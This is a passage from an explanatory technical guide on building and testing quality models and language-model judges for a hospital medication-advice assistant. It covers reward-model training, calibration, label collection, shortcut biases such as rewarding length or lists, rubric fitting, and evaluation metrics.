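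The five-quality model has five output layers on one language model, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It ranked responses slightly less well than the helpfulness model, but its scores give some idea of what is wrong with an answer. Separate scores also let the hospital require a minimum for correctness, whereas in a single overall score, polished writing can make up for a wrong dose. The obstacle is a shortage of data that rates each quality separately. HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues used, has only 20,000 samples, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) names it as one of the few good human-labelled sets with several qualities per response.

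### PrefBERT, a small scorer trained on ratings

A scorer can be much smaller than the models it judges. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters built from the text-encoding model ModernBERT. It takes a reference answer followed by the response as input, without the question. An output layer and a logistic function produce a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and a rating from 1 to 5 rescaled to the same range, so that a 4 becomes 0.75. The 19,000 training examples came from two existing rating datasets, and domain experts did not provide the labels.

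The main evidence for PrefBERT is indirect, because it comes from the answers of a small language model trained on PrefBERT's scores. For comparison, the team also trained the small model on scores from a reward model twenty times larger than PrefBERT. Four of the paper's authors then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They gave a 4 or 5 to 51% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers, compared with 38% for the untrained model and 32% for the one trained with the larger reward model, whose answers had grown to an average of 710 words. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, rated the two trained models almost equally.

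*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the paper by Liang, Li and colleagues, includes an example of how PrefBERT scores single responses. The prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save a television series. A 688-word reply that rejected the premise got a human rating of 1, and a 58-word appeal got a 4. PrefBERT ranked them correctly, scoring them 0.45 and 0.82, while the larger scorer ranked them the wrong way round. But 0.45 corresponds to a rating of 2.8, which is too high for a response that deserved the lowest mark. PrefBERT also could not check the word limit, because its input doesn't include the question. It can only detect that a response is much longer than the reference.

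The need for a reference answer is a serious limitation for the hospital. If a pharmacist had to write one for every new question, the scorer would save little work. The design would suit questions that the hospital's approved leaflets already answer.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A score is *calibrated* if it can be read as a probability, so that experts accept about 80% of the answers scored 0.8. Raw scores often aren't calibrated, even when they rank answers sensibly. Snorkel AI checked the small accept-or-reject classifier described earlier by asking people whether they preferred the scored responses to ChatGPT's, without telling them the source. Responses scored below 0.25 won 25% of the time, and those scored above 0.75 won 47%. Higher-scored responses won more often, but a score of 0.9 evidently doesn't mean a 90% chance of beating ChatGPT. The classifier was also trained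 to predict whether a response is acceptable, which is different from whether people prefer it to ChatGPT's.

*Platt scaling* repairs this with two numbers. The team takes labelled answers that the scorer has not trained on and finds the *a* and *c* that make

*p* = σ(*as* + *c*)

fit the verdicts best. Here *c* supplies the missing zero and *a* stretches or compresses the scale. If the fit gave *a* = 1.1 and *c* = 0.9, the two answers that scored 1.2 and 0.4 would have acceptance probabilities of 0.90 and 0.79. *Isotonic regression*, the main alternative, fits any rising staircase instead of one smooth curve, which makes it more flexible and hungrier for labels. Both methods need verdicts on single answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, because preferences contain no information about absolute quality. The *WildReward* team applied Platt scaling to the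 gap between two scores, which yields a well-founded confidence that one response beats another and still says nothing about whether either is acceptable.

Fitting two parameters doesn't take many labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the scorer they were testing, found about 100 enough. But a fit made on one set of questions can be inaccurate on another. They fitted theirs on answers to maths problems, 36% of them correct. On harder problems, where only 17% of answers were correct, it gave an average probability of 0.28. On programming answers, the maths fit reduced the typical gap between probability and outcome only from 0.16 to 0.14, while a new fit on 100 programming answers reduced it to 0.09. The hospital might therefore want separate fits for questions about doses and questions about storage. However, the 200 answers it has set aside for choosing thresholds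 include only 20 unacceptable ones, and dividing those between two fits would make each unreliable.

The gap in those figures is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers compute it by sorting answers into bands by score, finding the difference between the average score and the share of good answers in each band, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), whose model predicts a distribution over quality levels, reports an error of 5% on RewardBench, compared with 27% for the language model it started from. A low error doesn't mean a scorer can tell good answers from bad, since the one that gives every hospital answer 0.9 has an error of zero. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this failure. The constant scorer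 gets 0.09, and one that could tell good answers from bad would get less. Calibration also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it can't fix a scorer that ranks them badly.

### How many labels, and how clean

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training general-purpose reward models on 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, far more than a hospital could collect, at $2 to $5 for each human comparison. Wang and colleagues reached the scores in the table with only 6,766 training pairs.

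In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) trained a small reward model on different amounts of crowd workers' preferences. They measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on a choice where guessing would score about 50. The model scored 53.1 with 1,448 labels, 56.1 with 7,236 and 59.5 with 14,472, so ten times as many labels added about six points. The same kind of model scored 71.2 after training on only 989 preferences from MT-Bench, most of them from graduate students with relevant expertise. That expertise may not be the reason for the higher score, because the two test sets also differ. Choosing the longer response matched about 70% of the MT-Bench labels and 52% of the crowd workers', so the MT-Bench model may have learned little more than to prefer longer responses.

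*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives cleaner evidence that quality can outweigh quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data brought no improvement. But the first 290,000 or so pairs from a pool of 16 million checked ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. The team also compared ways of checking labels, measuring each by the average score on public benchmarks. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had written guidance for each pair, search engines and other tools. Checking by language models alone added 0.1 points. The batches of data in this comparison differed by up to 0.6 points before checking, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point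 gain is unlikely to be. The annotators were trained for the task but were not specialists, so pharmacists might gain less from a search engine, though they would presumably still benefit from having the patient's record.

Wrong labels do the most damage among the rarer kind of answer. Suppose that 720 of the hospital's training answers are acceptable and 80 are not, and that the pharmacists mislabel 5% of each. They would mark 36 good answers as unacceptable and 4 bad ones as acceptable. Of the 112 answers labelled unacceptable, almost a third would be fine. A second reading of every rejected answer would catch most of these errors, and it adds little work when only about one answer in seven needs it. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the preferences their checks had judged wrong, and adding them back to the training data, improved the model further.

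They also chose new pairs to label by looking for ones that resembled the model's current mistakes. The hospital could do the same using mistakes on answers held out from training, as long as it keeps the test set out of the search. To check whether more labels would help, it could train on 200, 400 and then 640 answers, measure performance on the remaining 160 each time, and repeat with different splits. If performance is still improving at 640, having pharmacists label more answers should help.

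### Labels made by rules

*Weak supervision* replaces some expert reading with rules. An expert writes rough rules, called labelling functions, that each either label an answer or abstain. A pharmacist might write one that labels an answer "unacceptable" if a dose lies outside the range in the hospital's drug guide, and another that labels an answer "acceptable" if it closely follows an approved leaflet. A *label model* then estimates how accurate each rule is and combines the rules' outputs into a probable label for every unread answer.

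Surprisingly, it can estimate accuracy without knowing any correct labels, from how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules always vote, make their errors independently and are equally accurate on good and bad answers. Write *c*ᵢ for twice rule *i*'s accuracy minus 1, and *E*ᵢⱼ for twice the agreement rate of rules *i* and *j* minus 1. Then *E*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ, and so

*c*₁² = *E*₁₂*E*₁₃/*E*₂₃.

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the three values of *E* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. As long as all three rules are better than chance, *c*₁ is 0.8 and rule 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3.

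The label model then weights each vote by the logarithm of the rule's odds of being right, which gives weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 for the three rules. If rule 1 votes "unacceptable" and the other two vote "acceptable", a majority vote would accept the answer, but the weighted votes almost cancel. The probability that the answer is acceptable is then 0.51, assuming that good and bad answers are equally common. This method also assumes that the rules make errors independently. Two rules that both reward length will often agree because of that shared bias, and the label model will overestimate their accuracy.

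Hauptvogel and colleagues tested the approach on preferences. They kept a small share of the original labels in each of several datasets and wrote rules that favoured, for example, longer responses, less varied vocabulary, more numbers or a more positive tone. They applied Snorkel's label model to the other pairs and added the ones it was most confident about to the training data. The gains depended on how many original labels there were:

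| Original labels | Score without rules | Best score with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14,472 crowd workers' preferences | 59.5 | no gain |
| 7,236 crowd workers' preferences | 56.1 | no gain |
| 2,895 crowd workers' preferences | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| 1,448 crowd workers' preferences | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 989 MT-Bench preferences | 71.2 | 78.2 |

The rules were of little use on the crowd workers' data because together they matched only 53% of the labels. Once a reward model had enough real labels to do better than that, the weak ones mostly added noise. With 1,448 real labels, adding 1,051 weak ones helped, but adding more made the results worse. The large gain on MT-Bench came from 16,522 newly generated pairs, but the test set had only 386 samples and the table shows the best of many runs. Because length agreed so well with the MT-Bench labels, some of the gain may also have come from learning a stronger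 preference for long responses.

None of these rules checked whether an answer was true. For a question about when Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the response "What year?" to one that gave the correct year, 1867. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well rules written by pharmacists would work, since those could check doses and interactions. Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest involving experts in writing the rules. Even with good rules, training a scorer is only useful if it learns something beyond them, because otherwise the hospital could use the rules directly.

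### How a scorer learns shortcuts

Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, even if the experts did not base their judgements on it. Suppose pharmacists label the answers and reject many short ones because they omit warnings. A scorer can reduce its loss by learning to give short answers low scores, which is far easier than learning which warnings matter. It will then give a long answer a higher score even if it omits the same warning.

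In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues traced such shortcuts from the training data to the finished models. They examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was formatting would minimise its loss by adding ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score of every response with a list. A real model uses much more information, but it may still learn some bonus for lists. Such a bonus rarely matters when two responses differ greatly in substance, but it almost always decides the comparison when they are otherwise equal.

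*Matched pairs* reveal this by keeping everything else equal. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The models being tested preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, well above the 65.5% in the training data.

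A lopsided preference may be justified, so the researchers also asked people, mostly crowd workers, to judge 100 pairs for each feature. People preferred lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and for vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority in more than half. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

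To fix this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly on lists and flattery, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did and the extra training overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so they would not have shown the original fault or the repair.

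The hospital can run the same check on a small scale. The team takes 40 answers that the pharmacists rejected, pads each with accurate but irrelevant sentences, and has a pharmacist confirm that the padded versions are still unacceptable. If the scores rise, the scorer is rewarding length. In a second set, the team could make the tone more confident or add a stock line about consulting a doctor. The team can add padded answers that score too high to the training data, labelled as rejected, but then needs new ones to test whether the retraining worked.

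## Fitting a language-model judge to expert standards

A small scorer has to learn from the hospital's 80 rejected answers both what a dangerous answer looks like and how much each fault matters to the pharmacists. A large language model used as a judge already has the pharmacology, and will mention bleeding when asked about warfarin and ibuprofen. But it hasn't learned which answers this hospital's pharmacists would accept. A team can add the pharmacists' standard by fitting a small model to the judge's outputs, training the judge itself, or fitting the written criteria in its prompt. Any of these turns a prompted judge into a quality model, provided the labels come from experts. In most of the published experiments, the labels came from hired annotators, ordinary users or other language models.

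### Misreading an answer or weighing it differently

Suppose the judge accepts an answer that a pharmacist rejects because it doesn't tell the nurse to call the prescriber. The judge may have missed the omission, or it may have registered the omission and treated it as minor. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call these two stages perception and prioritisation, and measured them separately. They had 21 language models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and also state, one attribute at a time, which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices:

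*P*(judge chooses A) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇).

Here *d*ᵢ records which response the judge found to have more of attribute *i*, *w*ᵢ is how strongly that attribute affects the judge's choice, and *b* is a constant.

Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, differing over whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful.

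The 85.9% somewhat overstates how often the judges agree, because it counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer whichever response came first. Agreement was also much lower on the attributes a hospital cares about most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges that agree can also be wrong, since models trained on similar text can all miss the same drug interaction.

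The hospital can diagnose disagreements between the judge and its own pharmacists by asking both the same short questions about 50 answers, such as whether the dose is right, whether the answer names the interaction, and whether it says whom to call. If their replies match but their verdicts don't, the problem is in the weights, which are easy to refit. If the judge gets the dose question wrong, new weights can compensate for the error but can't correct it.

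### Fitting a small model to the judge's outputs

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, leave the judge as it is and learn how to interpret its answers. They worked with conversations in which an assistant answered technical questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their rubric has eight questions about particular qualities, such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4. The method has four steps:

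1. The judge, GPT-3.5, receives the conversation with one question at a time, and the team records the probability it gives to each permitted answer.
2. The probabilities for all nine questions go into a small neural network. Each layer adds together two sets of weights, one that all annotators share and one that belongs to the annotator whose rating the network is predicting.
3. The network trains first on the annotators' answers to all nine questions, then on satisfaction alone.
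4. For a new conversation, the network gives a probability for each score a particular annotator might choose. The average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities, is the prediction.

For training, 24 professional annotators gave 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations. For testing, 13 of them rated 223 real conversations they had held with the assistant. The judge's own satisfaction scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. The network reduced the error to 0.78 when given only the judge's satisfaction answer, and to 0.42 when given all nine answers. The correlation with the annotators' ratings rose from 0.14 to 0.35. Without the weights for individual annotators, the error was 0.60 and the correlation was 0.20.

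The gains in error and in correlation are hard to reconcile. If ratings have a standard deviation of *σ* and predictions correlate with them at *r*, the typical error cannot be lower than *σ*√(1 − *r*²). On the simulated conversations, *σ* was about 0.82 and the reported correlation was 0.40, so the minimum error is 0.75, but the reported error was 0.40. The reported correlation and error can both be right only if they come from different groupings of the ratings, for example if the correlation was an average within annotators. The correlation is the more cautious guide, and by that measure the judge has improved but is still weak.

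Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network each annotator's answers to the eight specific questions, alongside the judge's, and the correlation on real conversations rose to 0.72. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from the judge's answers rather than from how the network combined them. However, some of the rise may have occurred because annotators who disliked a conversation marked it down on every question.

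A judge's explanation can contain useful information that its score leaves out. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, have the judge write an explanation and a score, *b*, and convert the explanation into a list of numbers, *x*. Their simplest model then predicts the human score as

*s* = *θ* · *x* + *αb* + *c*,

choosing *θ*, *α* and *c* to minimise the squared error, with a penalty on large weights. With *θ* = 0, *α* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula returns the judge's original score, so in principle the fitted judge need not be worse than the original. Other versions predict a category or a preference.

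The team fitted the formula to 859 labellers' ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. For Prometheus, a small language model already trained for judging, the mean squared error fell from 6.35 to 2.63, but the correlation with the labellers barely changed (0.317 to 0.323). For Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of similar size, the error fell from 4.70 to 2.70, but the correlation also fell, from 0.277 to 0.225. The fitting had mostly corrected the scale of the scores, not their ranking. That would not help the hospital, which could move its threshold instead. Ranking did improve on 2,030 ratings of chatbot responses, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.30 for Prometheus and from 0.22 to 0.29 for Llama.

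The result most relevant to medicine comes from synthetic pairs in which one of two fluent responses contains a serious error. With 680 training pairs, a version that compares the judge's explanations of the two responses raised Llama's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%. A wrong dose in a well-written answer is a similar fault, although planted errors may follow patterns that real ones don't. On another dataset, ranked by GPT-4, the same version reached 63.5%, below the 71.0% that Llama scored without fitting when it compared the two responses directly.

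LLM-Rubric depends on someone choosing good questions. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice for teams that have little more than users' thumbs up or down. A language model reads the task and some of the feedback and proposes criteria, rubrics and judge prompts, 17 in all by default. A search step picks the 30 most relevant candidates from these and a library of 48 existing metrics. The software scores the training examples with each of the 30, fits a regression to the human labels, keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, and fits the regression again. It discards any generated criterion whose weight is negative.

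With 30 candidates and fewer than 100 labels, ordinary regression would give erratic weights, particularly where candidates overlap. AutoMetrics uses partial least squares, which finds the combination that varies most closely with the labels. If *X* holds the standardised scores and *y* the labels, the weights are proportional to *X*ᵀ*y*, so each candidate's weight depends only on its own correlation with the labels. That makes the weights stable, but two candidates that both measure length will each be weighted as if the other were absent.

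Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked as people ranked them minus the share ranked the opposite way. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, tau rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for product descriptions and from 0.03 to 0.15 for code suggestions, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 for chatbot helpfulness. Adding labels beyond about 80 made little difference. With fewer, the method can do worse than the unfitted judge. For travel plans, with 37 training examples and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03.

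None of these labels came from people identified in the paper as experts. But experts can check a short list of weighted criteria, and Ryan and colleagues recommend that they do, because some criteria reflect accidents of a small sample. For example, if the fitted judge gave credit for mentioning paracetamol, a pharmacist could remove that criterion.

### Training the judge to write the verdict

A team can also train the language model directly on the labels. The team writes each labelled example as a prompt followed by the output it wants, perhaps a short explanation ending in "reject", and adjusts the model's weights to make that output more probable. To save computing power, many teams use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

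This way of training suits verdicts better than scores. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model assigned to the correct token, not on how it distributed the rest. Suppose a pharmacist gave an answer 5 out of 5. A judge that assigns 60% to "5" and 40% to "4" has a loss of 0.51, and so does one that assigns 60% to "5" and 40% to "1". Sahoo and colleagues cite this as a reason to have the language model write the explanation and a regression predict the score. In their tests on summaries, fine-tuning Prometheus gave a better correlation with the labellers than their regression did (0.37 against 0.32) but a larger squared error (3.62 against 2.63).

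JudgeLM, an early judge of this kind, learned from another language model's judgements, so it isn't a quality model fitted to expert labels. On the pairs with serious errors, Sahoo and colleagues found that it was right 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the unfitted Llama, when each scored the responses separately. CompassJudger-2, from 2025, uses tasks where the right verdict is known. Its developers had a model write several reasoned judgements of each example and trained on those that reached the right verdict. The same method would work with the pharmacists' labels, since they include verdicts but few explanations. But it can reward a judgement that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

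Cao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their own lighter method, which keeps the judge's attribute comparisons and refits only the 87 weights to the target labels. They used 17 datasets whose labels came from people, language models or benchmark answers. Averaged over the four judges on which they tried both methods, agreement with the labels was as follows:

| Training pairs per dataset | Refitting the weights | Fine-tuning the judge |
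|---|---|---|
| None (original judge) | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 32 | 67.5% | not tested |
| 128 | 69.0% | not tested |
| 256 | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| All (about 2,070 on average) | 71.9% | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning on 256 pairs per dataset did not improve the judges on average and made two of the four worse, but fine-tuning on all the data beat reweighting for three of the four. This is probably because a preference label doesn't show whether a judge misread the responses or weighed them wrongly. Reweighting corrects only the weighing, so it needs fewer labels but can't fix a misreading. Fine-tuning can correct both if it has enough examples.

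The hospital will need a different number of labels. In a preference dataset, either response may be the better one, so every label is informative. Nine in ten of the pharmacists' verdicts are "acceptable", so 256 verdicts would include only about 26 rejections.

### Fitting the written criteria

A judge can also be fitted to expert standards by rewriting its prompt, which the engineer in Snorkel AI's example did by hand. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) automated the rewriting in *Aligning Autoresearch*, using only texts that experts had written and no expert verdicts.

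They first showed that ordinary language-model judges did badly. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged which version was better, and preferred the replacement to the researchers' original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Language-model judges tend to favour text like their own, which may explain part of this preference. The results were worse when the grading used a rubric that a language model had generated for each paper, because the replacement then scored higher every time.

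The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section ought to cover, so they rewarded a conclusion that retold the whole paper and penalised researchers for details they had left out on purpose. To fix this, Li and colleagues optimised the instructions that a language model follows to write each rubric. In every round, they graded the original and the replacement with the current rubrics and measured the gap between their scores. They then gave another language model the instructions, the gap and the cases that had gone wrong, and asked it to revise the instructions so that real differences in quality would widen the gap. They also limited the length of the instructions, which stopped them from growing into an ever longer checklist.

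Eight papers were used to fit the judge and five to check the fit. Over seven rounds, the average score for the researchers' sections in those five papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the replacement sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

But the only label in this procedure is who wrote the text, so a rubric could widen the gap by rewarding anything common in human prose and rare in machine prose, whether or not it makes a paper better. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that their rubric also measures quality. They sorted human-written papers by quality and found that the best outscored GPT-5.6's writing by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. A rubric that detected only human authorship should have produced roughly equal gaps, since people wrote all of these papers.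 The evidence would be stronger if the weakest papers had scored below GPT-5.6's, assuming that some of them deserved to.

The team then trained a smaller language model to score well on the rubrics. Team members compared the trained and untrained models' writing blind, on sections of their own papers, and preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. They know those papers better than anyone, but they also designed the method. A similar experiment with stories had mixed results. Training raised the model's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author gets 10. But its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Evidently the rubrics neither rewarded a close match to the surface of human prose nor penalised a drift away from it.

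In a direct test, experts would rate good and bad texts by both people and machines, without knowing who or what wrote each one. The team would then check whether the rubric's scores follow the experts' ratings among the human texts and among the machine texts. This matters for the hospital because every answer it needs to score comes from its assistant. A rubric fitted to separate pharmacists' own answers from the assistant's might give all the assistant's answers low marks and rank them at random. The pharmacists have already accepted some of the assistant's answers and rejected others, which gives the hospital better data for fitting the rubric. It can run the same optimisation on those answers, so that the assistant wrote both sides of every comparison.

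The method also needs a capable judge to apply the criteria. When Li and colleagues gave their optimised rubrics for stories and encyclopedia articles to Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, it still ranked machine writing above the human originals.

### Criteria that experts write themselves

Experts can also write the criteria themselves, and a language model can be prompted to apply them without any fitting. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for individual health conversations. A language model checks each response against these criteria, and OpenAI compared the model's judgements with those of physicians.

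At the hospital, a rubric for the warfarin question might give 5 points for naming the bleeding risk, 3 for telling the nurse to contact the prescriber and 2 for suggesting a safer painkiller, and take off 8 for a wrong dose. An answer that names the risk and suggests a safer painkiller gets 7 out of 10. The judge then answers a series of narrow questions, which are easier to check than a verdict on the whole answer. But the pharmacists chose the weights by hand, and people can't always state the rules they follow. If an answer earns enough points to be accepted but the pharmacists reject it, the hospital can refit the weights to their verdicts, much as Cao and colleagues did.

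Disagreement among experts limits how often a language-model grader can agree with them. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. If two physicians read every case, a grader can match only one of them when they disagree, so even a perfect grader would agree with at most about 89% of individual verdicts, and one that scored 85% would be close to that limit.

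Clinicians also helped develop AMHART, a tool for checking how chatbots respond to adolescents who disclose anxiety or depression. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI Response Tool* (2026) describes how clinicians reviewed candidate items for their evidence base, objectivity and clinical importance. The developers kept a subset on which raters agreed well. They checked three language models against human reference labels, then used them as a panel to apply the items to conversations between simulated adolescents and four chatbots. The chatbots covered more of the applicable items for anxiety than for depression, and more for moderate cases than for severe ones.

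Raters use AMHART's items to check whether a response contains content that clinical guidelines recommend. This keeps the items objective, which is probably one reason raters could agree on them. However, a chatbot could include every recommended element and still phrase them in a way that puts off a distressed teenager. Written criteria work best where experts would point to something present or missing in the text, which is also where Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed most.

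### When written criteria suffice and when fitting pays

In the broadest comparison of simple and elaborate graders, the simple ones did better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested five methods on four sets of expert-graded responses, covering persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to get harmful output from a model. The best method was to give a language model one rubric and ask for a score. This reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, having a language model refine the rubric, and optimising the prompt automatically all did consistently worse.

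The baselines included Prometheus and GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, so some of that reduction probably comes from a stronger judge rather than a better method. Dev and colleagues found that the optimised prompts tended to overfit to synthetic validation data, but this is weak evidence about prompts fitted to several hundred real expert labels.

Their finding on separate criteria appears to contradict LLM-Rubric, where asking eight extra questions accounted for most of the improvement, but LLM-Rubric fitted the combination of answers to people's ratings. Breaking a judgement into parts may help only if a team has labels to learn how to combine them. Cao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Putting the six most important attributes for each dataset into a judge's prompt as a rubric raised agreement with the reference labels by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fitting weights to the judge's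 separate comparisons on the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points. The fitted version did clearly better for three of the four judges and no better for the fourth.

In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues also compared the single-rubric grader with non-experts. In several cases the grader was at least as accurate, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That is a reason for the hospital not to hire lay readers to grade answers about medicines, but it leaves open whether the grader could replace a pharmacist.

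A sensible order for the hospital is to start with the cheapest option and move on only if it falls short:

| What the hospital finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts mostly match the pharmacists' | Keep the written criteria and fit nothing |
| The judge answers specific questions correctly but reaches different verdicts | Fit weights to its answers |
| The pharmacists reject answers for reasons the rubric doesn't mention | Optimise the rubric on accepted and rejected answers, then have a pharmacist edit it |
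| The judge gets specific questions wrong | Give it the drug guide or use a stronger model, and fine-tune if there are thousands of labels |

It can make these comparisons on the 800 training answers and keep the test set for the judge it chooses. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome per fitted weight, so 80 rejections would be enough for about eight questions. Fine-tuning a large judge on so few rejections would be risky, but it becomes a better option as labels accumulate. Arena, a company that collects public votes on pairs of model responses, found that its trained model beat prompted judges.

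Fitting also creates work that is mostly unnecessary with a written rubric. Ryan and colleagues found that criteria produced with one language model performed worse when another model applied them, so the hospital would have to refit whenever it replaced the judge's underlying model. Fine-tuned judges can also lose accuracy as the responses they score change. The hospital should therefore store the pharmacists' labels with the full text of each question and answer, so that it can fit the next judge without asking the pharmacists to reread the answers.

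## Testing the quality model against experts

Once the hospital has fitted its quality model and set a threshold, it runs the model on the 200 test answers and compares the verdicts with the pharmacists'.

| Pharmacists' label | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Unacceptable | 6 | 14 | 20 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable answers that the model accepts, here 162/180 = 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, here 14/20 = 0.70. *Youden's J* combines the two:

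*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts answers at random has a J of 0, whatever share it accepts.

The model agrees with the pharmacists on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%. A rule that accepts every answer agrees on 180, or 90%. But the rule has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, compared with 0.60 for the model. Kappa is also 0 for this rule, but like overall agreement, it depends on the share of answers that are acceptable. If half the test answers were unacceptable, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would agree with the pharmacists only 80% of the time, while its J would still be 0.60.

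J gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit a hospital. A model with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 also has a J of 0.60. It would let through 2 of the 20 bad answers instead of 6, but reject 54 good ones instead of 18. The hospital should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside J.

Twenty unacceptable answers are also too few to estimate specificity precisely. Its 95% interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so the model might miss half of all unacceptable answers or only one in seven. Sensitivity rests on 180 answers, so its interval is much narrower, from 0.85 to 0.94. The interval for J runs from about 0.37 to 0.76. To estimate specificity to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 80 unacceptable answers, which means reading about 800 random ones. Oversampling flagged answers would reduce the number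 to read.

### Why random splits flatter the model

Those intervals account only for chance variation in which answers landed in the test set. A random split causes a different error, which adding more test answers won't reduce. Suppose nurses keep asking about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the 1,200 labelled answers include five replies to that question. Two-thirds of the answers go into training, so a reply in the test set has a 1 − (1/3)⁴ ≈ 99% chance of having at least one near-copy in the training set. The model can then score the test answer correctly by matching it to the near-copy, without having learned anything about drug interactions.

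The remedy is to keep related answers together when splitting the data. If the team splits by question, all answers to a question and its reworded versions go to the same side, so the test measures how the model handles questions it has not seen. If the team splits by generating system, it trains on answers from some versions of the assistant and tests on answers from another. This checks whether the model relies on patterns specific to one version, such as a phrase that often opens its bad answers, which become useless once the hospital replaces that version. If the team splits by date, it trains on older answers and tests on newer ones, which also brings in new drugs and revised guidance. A hospital that retrains its assistant every month will always be scoring answers from a new version, so it should give the most weight to a test that holds out the latest version and removes questions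 repeated from the training data.

An experiment with a different kind of scorer shows why removing repeats matters even after a split by date. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on papers published before 2025 to score how plausibly three research ideas belong together. Its 10,000 highest-scoring combinations, out of 1.14 million, included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025, 36 times as many as expected by chance. But 1,013 of those 2,424 were repeats, whose ideas had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The top 10,000 included 72% of the repeats and only 2% of the 1,411 new combinations, a little over twice the chance rate.

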